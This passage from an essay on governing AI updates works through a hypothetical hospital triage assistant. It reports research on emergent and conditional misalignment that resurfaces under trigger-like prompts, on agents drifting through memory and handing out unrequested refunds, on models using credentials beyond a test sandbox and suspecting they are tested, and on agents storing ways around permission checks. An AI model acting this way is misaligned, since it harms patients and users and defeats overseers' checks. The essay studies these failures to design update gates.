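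Another explanation is that the extra training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the best-behaved models deteriorated most. It fits less well with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two more explanations. One is that related concepts lie close together inside a model, so training that changes one also shifts the others. The other is that the training makes the model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in them. The persona explanation has the strongest support so far, because researchers could increase and decrease the behaviour.

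### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such a repair may be incomplete. Misaligned models given up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the usual tests, but they misbehaved again when a prompt asked for the answer to be formatted like Python code, which resembled the original training data.

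Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. One GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another mixture, 20 percent of the examples were insecure code. Fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to ordinary prompts were then misaligned, compared with 22 percent when the instructions resembled a coding task.

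These experiments were small and artificial, but they suggest how a fault might get past the hospital's gate. If the supplier trained its assistant on records from many clinics, and one clinic's notes were full of bad decisions, the assistant might rank patients badly only when given that clinic's form.

A change of settings can also expose a fault. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more power or resources than its task needed. Its share of good answers was about 1 percentage point lower than that of a model trained only on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, and 30 points lower when it did not. It gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off. A supplier that switched off reasoning to save money could therefore expose users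 to a fault that had been in the model's weights for months.

Kaplan also ran each unchanged model twice to measure how much its results varied by chance, a check that many studies of drift omit. In a preliminary run, a single score across seven traits did not change even though self-interested behaviour had clearly increased. The result comes from two small models and deliberately harmful training, so it does not show how often ordinary updates cause such shifts.

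### Drift through memory

An assistant with a memory can change without anybody releasing a new version. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains how the agent stores episodes that received good feedback and consults them when it meets a similar situation. Each stored episode can affect later decisions, which may then become stored episodes too.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from earlier tasks. The researchers gave a coding agent harmful requests before and after it had accumulated strategies from such tasks, and found that it had become less safe. In a simulated customer service job, an agent began offering refunds that nobody had requested, presumably because refunds had earned good ratings. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have given no warning.

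Suppose the hospital's assistant counts a ranking as successful if no nurse overrules it. On crowded nights, nurses have little time to overrule anything, so the assistant would store even its worst rankings as successes and repeat them on quieter nights.

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) argues that stored memories, retrieved documents and changes to an agent's policies can alter how the agent refuses requests or defers to people after the model has passed its safety tests. The position paper, which reports no experiment of its own, also points out that rolling back the weights leaves the memory unchanged. The hospital would therefore need a way to restore each separately and a record of which notes the assistant had used for each decision.

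### Update opacity

An update can leave expert users unable to explain why a model now gives a different output for the same input. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this update opacity. A nurse faces it, for example, if an AI assistant ranks her notes as routine when it would have ranked the same notes as urgent last week, and she cannot find out why.

Nurses learn over months when to rely on the assistant. An update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing, and the harm comes from their outdated trust. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) extend the idea to any change that could affect a system's outputs or how people should interpret them, including a redesigned screen or a new rule about who checks the results.

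Users can lack usable information for three reasons. The information may never have been recorded. It may be out of the user's reach, for instance in a technical document that a nurse has no time to open during a shift. Or the nurse may have it in front of her but find it too technical or too vague to use.

Ferrario and Hatherley want developers to tell each group of users about the changes that matter to its work. Users who were told about every change would soon stop reading the notices, and users who were told nothing would keep relying on habits that no longer fit. Stopping updates would leave the assistant out of date as diseases and forms change.

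Developers often do not know why retraining altered a particular answer, so a full explanation of a change to the weights may be impossible. The supplier could still tell nurses which patients the new version ranks differently. Telling a nurse that it now ranks more patients with dizziness as routine would help more than describing the training data.

### Updates that make a system safer

Large changes can also be improvements. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became much harder to trick into answering sensitive questions. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

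Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, which could account for part of that drop. If the figures reflect real use, a customer who kept Mythos 5 because it was familiar would have kept a model about 13 times as likely to break out of its limits in this way. Such a large improvement also makes the service record of Mythos 5 a poor guide to its successor. A company that had spent months learning how Mythos 5 misbehaved would have to learn again how often, and in what circumstances, the new model did.

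### How much a developer can predict

Most updates preserve most behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite a project that monitored ChatGPT over time and found that most shifts on common tests were smaller than 5 percent. Many of the services in the tracking study ran for months without a detectable change. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice left the Qwen model's self-interested behaviour almost unchanged.

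Whether an update preserves enough of a system's behaviour to keep its safety record depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose the old version ranked 3,000 urgent patients without missing one, which supports a claim that it misses at most one in 1,000. If an update preserves 98 percent of those rankings, the new version misses one urgent patient in 50, which is 20 times that limit. To be confident that the new version was still within the limit, the hospital would need to check 3,000 urgent patients and find no changed rankings. Testing the new version from scratch would take the same number of patients.

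The hospital can at least compare the two versions in an afternoon by running both on old records. It can take past patients whom the old version ranked as urgent and check that the new one does too. But the records contain only past diseases and forms. An AI update may therefore be a small step, in Downer's sense, for common cases, but the hospital usually cannot tell whether it is also a small step for rare ones.

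Some effects of an update can be predicted without a test. If the supplier removes the assistant's permission to discharge patients, and software outside the model enforces this, no change to the model, including retraining, can restore the permission.

Developers know some warning signs in retraining, such as incorrect training data, even if it covers only a narrow subject, and training that continues after the model has learned its task. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became active before their ordinary tests detected misbehaviour. Checking this feature requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial product does not have.

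Predicting which individual cases will go wrong is harder. Sheng and Lu tested several signals on cases that the old version had answered correctly. Low confidence in the new version's answer was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often helped. No signal worked best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped. The hospital could use such a signal to decide which patients a nurse should check first, but it could not assume that the others were safe.

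## Rules for approving updates

Nobody can reliably predict which patients an update will rank wrongly, so the hospital needs a rule for which updates to accept. It could freeze the assistant at one version, re-approve every change, approve a range of changes in advance, or accept updates freely and watch for problems. Each approach depends on a different assumption about how predictable changes are.

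| Approach | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | Changes are too unpredictable to risk, and the old version will stay safe | A new disease reaches the city, or someone finds a security flaw |
| Re-approve every change | Nobody can predict a change's effects, but reviewers can measure them in time | Updates arrive faster than reviewers can test them |
| Approve a range in advance | Developers can say now what they will change and which test would reveal a bad result | A change has an effect that the planned test does not measure |
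| Release and monitor | Nobody needs to predict the effects, because any harm will be visible, bearable and reversible | The harm is rare, slow to appear or fatal |

*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally freeze their machine learning medical devices once regulators have authorised them. Freezing keeps a device's service record relevant only while its surroundings stay the same, as the reuse of Ariane 4's software showed. The hospital may be unable to freeze its assistant, because the company that supplies the underlying model can change or retire it.

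### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can instead describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued a new version under the same title in August 2025.

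A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, how often it will happen, whether every user will get it, and whether it will install automatically. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set beforehand. The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

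The supplier of the hospital's assistant might plan to retrain it every three months on new intake notes. The protocol could require each new version to rank 3,000 urgent patients, none of them used in training, without missing any. A plan for replacing the underlying model with whatever is best next year would be much harder to write, because nobody knows yet what new mistakes that model might make. A plan is not blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The FDA will consider plans for updates that install themselves, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

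The manufacturer must compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold back the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable when a server crashes halfway through a test, but a manufacturer who used it freely would get extra chances to pass a bad version.

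The guidance is not binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or seek a court order.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, a program made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Under its authorised plan, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

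*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 41.0 percent of those cases and version 2 detected 44.6 percent. Of the patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 86.6 percent and version 2 cleared 88.0 percent. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two.

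Version 2 could pass only if testing showed that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at either detecting the disease or clearing patients without it. It passed comfortably, but the margin is wide enough that a version that missed eight more of the 83 patients would have been within it. The plan also set fixed minimums of 30 percent for detection and 80 percent for clearing patients, which limited how far performance could fall over a series of updates.

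The plan worked as intended here, but the study provides limited evidence about safety in use. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and data from the same 300 patients had already supported the authorisation of version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did not follow new patients whose doctors used version 2.

### How common the plans are

Plans are uncommon among authorised AI devices. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had one, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek's team called this a possible missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent, so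 the two teams may have selected devices differently.

There is little evidence on how devices perform after changes made under a plan. Dabek's team examined public summaries of the plans and found that 72 percent covered all the elements the FDA recommends, but that does not show that the updates worked. The FDA's database of adverse events is also little help because, as *AEGIS* points out, no one has to report a gradual decline in accuracy.

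The FDA has resisted replacing review before sale with monitoring after release for at least one group of devices. It refused a petition to waive that review for software that helps radiologists detect disease, and reaffirmed its preference for change control plans, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

Generative AI may lead the FDA to rely more on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper that imposes no new requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency recognises that a device can change through its prompts, retrieved documents and safeguards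 as well as its model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the paper also covers products built on another company's model, which that company may update after the device is on sale. The hospital's supplier is in this position, and a change control plan is of little use to it because the other company controls the updates.

### Software updates in vehicles

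UN Regulation 156, in effect since 2021, covers software updates for vehicles in countries that have adopted it. The EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates before it can get a type of vehicle approved. It must track the software in its vehicles and check whether each update affects an approved system, such as the brakes or steering. If the approval no longer covers the changed system, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority.

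The regulation lets manufacturers release minor updates themselves but requires fresh approval for important ones. This works if manufacturers can tell which updates are important, which is easier for a new map colour than for a retrained model that recognises pedestrians.

If an installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous software or enter a safe state. This protects drivers from a half-installed update, but not from one that installs correctly and then makes the car brake too late.

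The United States relies more on correcting problems afterwards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they discover a safety defect, which they can often correct with an update sent over the internet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for an update that strengthened Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Four months later, after further crashes involving updated cars, the federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Within months of Waymo's June 2026 recall, its cars were again driving into construction zones. An update can reach every car within days, but testing is still needed to show that it has fixed the problem.

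### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk AI system. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. The company must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

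As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the company defined them in advance and recorded them in its technical documentation. This resembles an American change control plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A description such as "Will retrain periodically to maintain accuracy" might cover almost any change, while one that named the data, the method and the pass mark would set a real limit.

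The definition is also hard to apply, because the company has to know whether a change affects compliance before it can decide whether the change needs a new assessment. For a retrained model, it can usually find this out only by testing, even if the change turns out to be exempt.

Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes that do not require reassessment can still matter to users. Retraining might make the hospital's assistant better with young adults and slightly worse with elderly patients while the overall results stay within the assessed range. The supplier would not need a new assessment, but nurses should check elderly patients more often. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a separate, lower threshold for telling users about a change.

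The Act lists systems that sort emergency patients as high-risk, so it would cover the hospital's assistant if the hospital were in the EU. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

### When frontier developers reassess a model

Companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves when an update needs a new assessment. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind under its Frontier Safety Framework. Outside requirements come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026.

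| Framework or law | What calls for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026 version) | A public release significantly more capable than the models in the last risk report, with a new report every three to six months |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use a model, or an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
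| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | The first outside release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | A change that materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, and in most cases every six months for its most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, which requires a published report |

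The companies' frameworks mainly respond to gains in capability. This makes sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which a weak model cannot provide, but it is less suitable for changes in behaviour. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users did not make it much more capable, so a capability threshold would probably not have triggered a new assessment.

The EU code covers more kinds of change because its test is whether the old safety argument still holds. A developer that deliberately makes a change that undermines that argument must finish the new assessment before release. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides that a model is substantially modified, but lets the developer choose the criteria. None of these rules requires a public authority to approve an update before release.

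Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an approval rule based partly on time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, even if the developer had not released the model to the public. His outline for legislation also includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

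*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that such a wait might reduce. A coding agent could discover a way around a permission check and store it as a reusable skill. If developers train the next model on the agent's work, that model may inherit the shortcut, and deleting the original skill will not remove it from the new model. A wait gives developers time to find the shortcut before they train on it.

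How much protection a 90-day wait gives depends on what happens during it. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a Therac-25 in Texas treated patients for two years before its first serious accident there. Ninety days could be enough to reveal a common fault or run a thorough set of tests, but a rare fault might not appear in that time. If the developer can go ahead on day 91 whatever the tests have found, the wait delays the update but doesn't act as a conservative gate.

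### The parts of a technical gate

Legal rules determine when a change needs review. A particular version goes into use only if it passes a technical gate, which usually has several stages.

Approval begins with a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that every version must pass. The hospital's suite might contain 500 past emergencies, including every one that an earlier version missed. Using the same cases each time lets the hospital compare versions, but developers who see the results each month may tune the assistant to those cases. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. The hospital could keep half of its cases secret and add new ones without removing the old.

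A version that passes then runs on live cases without affecting them, as in the silent trial described earlier. The FDA is considering this kind of trial for generative AI devices. Release then proceeds in stages, each no larger than the record so far supports.

During each stage, the hospital needs stop criteria, which are limits set in advance that halt the release when a measurement crosses them. Suppose nurses normally overrule 2 percent of routine rankings. Among the first 1,000 patients whom a new version ranks as routine, they would be expected to overrule about 20 rankings. If the hospital stops the release at 35 overruled rankings, a version no worse than the old one would trigger a false alarm less than once in 600 trials. If the new version doubled the true overrule rate, the hospital would stop it about 80 percent of the time. The criterion works only if nurses check the rankings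 as carefully as before. If they are too busy to do so, they could overlook errors, and the hospital could fail to stop a bad version.

Finally, the hospital should check rollback before release as well as after a failure. A new version might store patients' notes in a format that the old version cannot read. The hospital would then be unable to return to the old version, even if the new one had passed every medical test.

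### A simulated test of an update gate

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They prepared useful upgrades and deliberately faulty ones. Some of the faulty upgrades included requests for wider permissions or made it harder to recover after a failure.

Qin and colleagues compared three versions of a system. One never upgraded, another installed every upgrade immediately, and the third used a gate. The gate checked each upgrade's compatibility, tried it in isolation, ran it silently beside the old version, and monitored it after activation. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times, with six rounds of upgrades each time.

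| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Upgrades without a gate | Upgrades with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The gate cut unsafe activations by 60 percentage points, while task success fell by 5.5 points. This drop could be due to chance ($p = 0.094$), but Qin and colleagues think the gate probably does reduce task success modestly.

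In their figures, the gate kept about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, although they also conclude that it kept most of it. Compared with a frozen system, which never changed, upgrading raised task success by 7.4 points without the gate and 1.9 points with it. The frozen system was just as safe as the gated one and almost as successful. The results vary too much between runs to settle how much of the benefit a gate preserves, but they are a reason to include a frozen version in any such comparison.

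The silent run revealed 40 percent of the regressions that the gate detected before activation, and isolated testing had missed all of that 40 percent. In one common problem, an upgrade retried a failed action too often, which happened only with the timing of live operation. Rollback was less dependable, restoring safe operation about 80 percent of the time when Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot's sensors or movements after an upgrade.

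The simulation shows that the stages can work together against known kinds of fault. It cannot show how often real upgrades have such faults, because Qin and colleagues planted the faults and designed the checks that looked for them. It also cannot show how well the gate would work with worn motors, delayed signals or a person standing beside the robot. The simulator can return the arm to an earlier position instantly, but a real arm may be holding something heavy when its software changes. Even if all 90 rounds were independent, the rule of three would still allow a rate of unsafe activations of up to about 3 percent.

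### The hospital's monthly update

None of the four approaches on its own suits the hospital's assistant. Freezing it would leave it out of date, and releasing every update would expose patients to mistakes that doctors might take weeks to discover.

Re-approving each version is safer, but a silent trial at one hospital would take five months. Ten similar hospitals could together collect the 3,000 urgent cases needed in two weeks. If doctors took another six weeks to establish which patients had been urgent, each version would be ready about two months after its release. The trials could overlap, so the hospitals would not have to skip any versions. The April version would go into use in June, while the May version was still on trial. The supplier would have to keep several versions running at once, and the results would apply only to hospitals with similar patients and intake notes.

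The hospital could approve in advance changes with limited and testable effects, such as adding an abbreviation to the assistant's glossary. It would still run the regression suite, but would not need a new trial each time. It should not treat retraining as routine just because it happens every month. An urgent security fix needs faster approval, and the hospital could have nurses check every ranking until the normal tests were complete.

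The hospital could also make an update less dangerous by running the old and new versions together at first. Separate software would put a patient in the urgent queue if either version ranked the patient as urgent, so an emergency would land in the routine queue only if both versions missed it. The old version's record would remain relevant, because the new version could only add patients to the urgent queue. That queue would be longer, however. If the versions disagreed about 5 percent of patients, all of those patients would go into it, and the hospital would have to make sure that they did not delay the other urgent patients.

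### Small changes that add up

A rule that reviews only large changes can let through many small ones that together make a system unsafe. Suppose the assistant misses one urgent patient in 2,000, and the hospital accepts any update that makes this rate no more than 10 percent worse than last month's. If every update uses the full allowance, the rate after $n$ updates is

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000} \times 1.1^n.$$

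The eighth update would push the assistant's miss rate above the hospital's limit of one in 1,000. After a year, the assistant would miss about one in 640, more than three times as many as at the start, even though every update had followed the rule.

The hospital would probably not notice any single step. To reliably detect a rise from one miss in 2,000 to one in 1,818, it would need roughly three million urgent patients for each version. It could therefore find no significant difference from the previous month each time it checked, while the assistant steadily got worse.

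Two of the faulty upgrades that Qin and colleagues designed passed the initial checks. One raised the rate of abnormal behaviour by 0.04, below the rejection threshold of 0.05. The other weakened the robot's ability to recover, but stayed within the permitted range. The silent run or later monitoring caught them. However, five upgrades like the first could raise the rate by 0.2 without any of them crossing the threshold.

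The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference point as well as with its predecessor. The FDA requires testing against the original device, and a rule that no version of the assistant may miss more than one urgent patient in 1,000 would serve the same purpose. Either comparison needs enough cases to detect the total decline, which is easier to detect than each step because it is larger.

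Small changes can also interact in ways that a running total would not reveal, as they did in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. Gong and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sequences of updates as well as each accepted change, and tracing what later systems inherit from earlier ones. They also warn that the evaluator may drift. If the hospital regularly retrained its grading model on the assistant's rankings that the grader had approved, the grader and the assistant could come to share a mistake, and the scores would stay high.

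Regular reviews can catch the combined effect of updates that are each too small to require a review. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, even without a large increase in computing power. The hospital could require a full review every six months, or sooner if the assistant's rankings had changed for more than 5 percent of a fixed set of patients since the last review. It should count all the changes since that review together, so that a supplier could not avoid scrutiny by splitting a large update into small ones.

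## The case for conservative gates and the cost of delay

A two-month trial protects patients from a bad version of the hospital's assistant, but it also keeps a good version from them for two months. A conservative gate accepts that cost, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A wrong release can do much more harm than a wrong delay, or harm that is harder to reverse.
2. Evidence gathered before release cannot rule that harm out.
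3. Waiting, or limiting use, produces evidence or exposes fewer people.
4. The gate will hold under pressure.

If all four are true, the burden of proof should be on the people who want to release a system to show that it is safe enough.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose a version is dangerous with probability $p$ and would then cause harm $H$. Waiting for a trial costs $C$, and the trial catches a share $d$ of dangerous versions. If the hospital releases the version at once, the expected harm is $pH$. If it waits, it pays $C$ and still suffers the harm from dangerous versions that the trial misses, which comes to $p(1-d)H + C$. Waiting is better when

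$$p \times d \times H > C.$$

The deaths or other harm that a delay prevents must be measured in the same unit as the harm it causes. Suppose a retrained version of a hospital's model is slightly better with elderly patients. It has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case ten patients would die before anyone noticed. A two-month trial would catch 80 percent of dangerous versions, but two months without the improvement would lead to an expected 0.2 deaths. The trial would prevent an expected $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 0.4$ deaths, so the hospital should wait.

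The rule also shows when to stop waiting. If the version passes the first trial, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. A second trial, even one that caught 80 percent of the remaining dangerous versions, would prevent only about 0.08 expected deaths, while the added delay would cause another 0.2.

Now suppose that a new disease has reached the city and the current version ranks patients who have it as routine. An update corrects this, and two months without it would lead to three deaths. The trial would still prevent only 0.4 deaths, so the hospital should release the update without it. But the hospital should first look for another way to protect those patients during the trial. If a nurse could see everyone with the symptoms immediately, waiting might lead to only 0.1 deaths, and the trial would be worthwhile again.

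In practice, nobody knows $p$ for a new version, but the hospital can still calculate the threshold above which it should wait, $C/(dH)$. For the retrained version, this threshold is 2.5 percent. If a dangerous version would kill 1,000 people instead of ten, the threshold would be one in 4,000. A supplier with a good record might be able to show that the chance of its new version being dangerous is below 2.5 percent, but hardly any supplier could show that it is below one in 4,000. Suppliers therefore need more evidence to justify a release when the possible harm is larger.

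This reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone can imagine a harm large enough to justify any delay. The factor $d$ provides some protection, since someone who wants to wait has to explain what they would learn by waiting. If they would learn nothing, $d$ is zero and waiting is pointless, however large the harm.

### Lives lost while waiting

Delay can also kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared two policies for driverless cars. One allowed sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were nearly perfect. In an example from RAND's summary of the research, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that went on sale in 2020 and became 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035 would save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, compared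 with 580,000 if sales began in 2040 with nearly perfect cars.

Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and more in the near term in most. This is partly because cars in the model improve faster when they drive more. The result depends on that assumption and on the early cars really being safer. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the work.

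The study is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but it does not show that a gate is unnecessary. Even the early policy has a condition for release, and somebody has to check that the cars meet it. Kalra also thought the best policy probably lay between early release and waiting for near-perfection, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

Some of the benefit is now measurable. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police, though Waymo admits that no perfectly fair comparison exists. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance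 Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reports an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024.

These figures give a rough estimate of the harm caused by delay. If passengers would otherwise travel with average human drivers, every million miles that Waymo's cars do not drive leads to about three more injury crashes. To justify stopping a service that covers ten million miles a month, a regulator would need to expect the stop to prevent more than 31 injury crashes a month.

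Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it does not show how much benefit is lost under California's freeway ban. Waymo's service on city streets continued under the ban, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The state therefore gave up little of the measured benefit.

A lower death toll can also hide who is being hurt. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that driverless cars cut annual American road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car running a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars. He treats being no worse than human drivers as one of several conditions, along with obeying road rules and not shifting risk onto any one group. But he agrees that once cars are at least as safe as human drivers, waiting for a better average is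 not a good reason to keep them off the road.

The premise that a wrong release is worse than a wrong delay is weak for driverless cars, because deaths caused by delay are as permanent as deaths caused by crashes, and there may be more of them. The premise is much stronger for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a regulator can end a delay at any time but cannot recall a released pathogen or a model whose weights are public.

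### How much evidence is enough

Supporters of early release need evidence too. Kalra told RAND that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver. To have a 50 percent chance of showing a 10 percent improvement with 95 percent confidence, a company would have to drive its cars 27 billion miles, about 100 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 270 deaths over that distance, and the safer cars would cause about 243. Over a shorter distance, the gap would be smaller and chance alone could easily account for it.

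Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can show a difference in them far sooner. But Koopman points out that the result may not hold after the next software update, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover years of updates.

A conservative gate can open even if no evidence before release can rule out harm, because it only has to require evidence that the danger is small enough for the planned use. The limits of testing matter less when the possible harm is small or the first stage of release is short. A wrong suggestion from a program that tidies the hospital's staff rota is annoying, but a manager can correct it the same day. Such a program could pass after an afternoon's testing, even if nobody had ruled out every fault.

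The premise is strongest when the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of error in the safety analysis matters, as in the lifeboat argument.

### Safety through trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying new things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule that nobody may try anything until they have shown it to be safe prevents the mistakes, but also prevents people from learning from them. He contrasted anticipation, preventing particular dangers in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. Anticipation works if people know which dangers are coming, but otherwise they may spend their money on the wrong defences and have less left to deal with the danger that arrives.

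Supporters of conservative gates usually cite uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Wildavsky saw it as a reason to experiment and to stay able to recover. Which approach is better depends largely on whether people could recover from the first serious mistake. If the hospital's assistant gives a patient with a sprained ankle too high a priority, the staff lose a few minutes and learn from the error. An engineered pathogen might kill millions of people before anyone learned how to stop it.

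People also learn from mistakes only if somebody records them. American companies have to report crashes involving their driverless cars, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate how often those companies' cars crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

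Even a recorded mistake can happen again, as it did when Waymo's cars returned to driving into construction zones.

People can still learn while a gate is in place. After the California ban, Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety. It can discover how its software handles a construction zone while a person is ready to brake. Silent trials and small first stages also allow mistakes but limit the damage. Wildavsky's argument is a good reason to prefer such measures to a complete stop, and a reason to distrust any delay during which nobody tests anything.

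### Rivals who do not wait

Holding back one developer may achieve little if others can carry on. The Californian order applied to Waymo, and Land Line reports that in the same period Aurora announced plans to have 30,000 of its driverless trucks on American highways by 2030. Aurora's trucks may handle construction zones better than Waymo's cars, but restricting Waymo doesn't show whether they do.

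The waiting rule can take this into account. Let $r$ be the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. Waiting then prevents the harm only if the rival does not cause it, so the rule becomes

$$p \times d \times (1-r) \times H > C.$$

If $r$ is 90 percent, waiting prevents only a tenth as much harm as it would without the rival.

$r$ is close to zero for the hospital, because no rival can install another assistant in its emergency department. It could be high for a frontier developer worried about engineered pathogens if a competitor is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. But the developer has an obvious incentive to overestimate $r$. If three companies each believe the other two will release a dangerous model anyway, all three may release one that none would have released alone.

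This objection mostly supports gates that apply to every developer, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. It does not apply to harms confined to a developer's own customers, because those customers are safer while the system is on hold, whatever a rival does.

### Gates under commercial pressure

A gate that opens whenever someone important wants it to causes delay and provides little protection. NASA's launch constraint before the *Challenger* disaster was such a gate, because a manager kept waiving it. In the example of the retrained version, suppose executives overruled the trial half the time when it revealed a danger. The trial would then prevent 0.2 deaths instead of 0.4, which is no more than the delay would cause.

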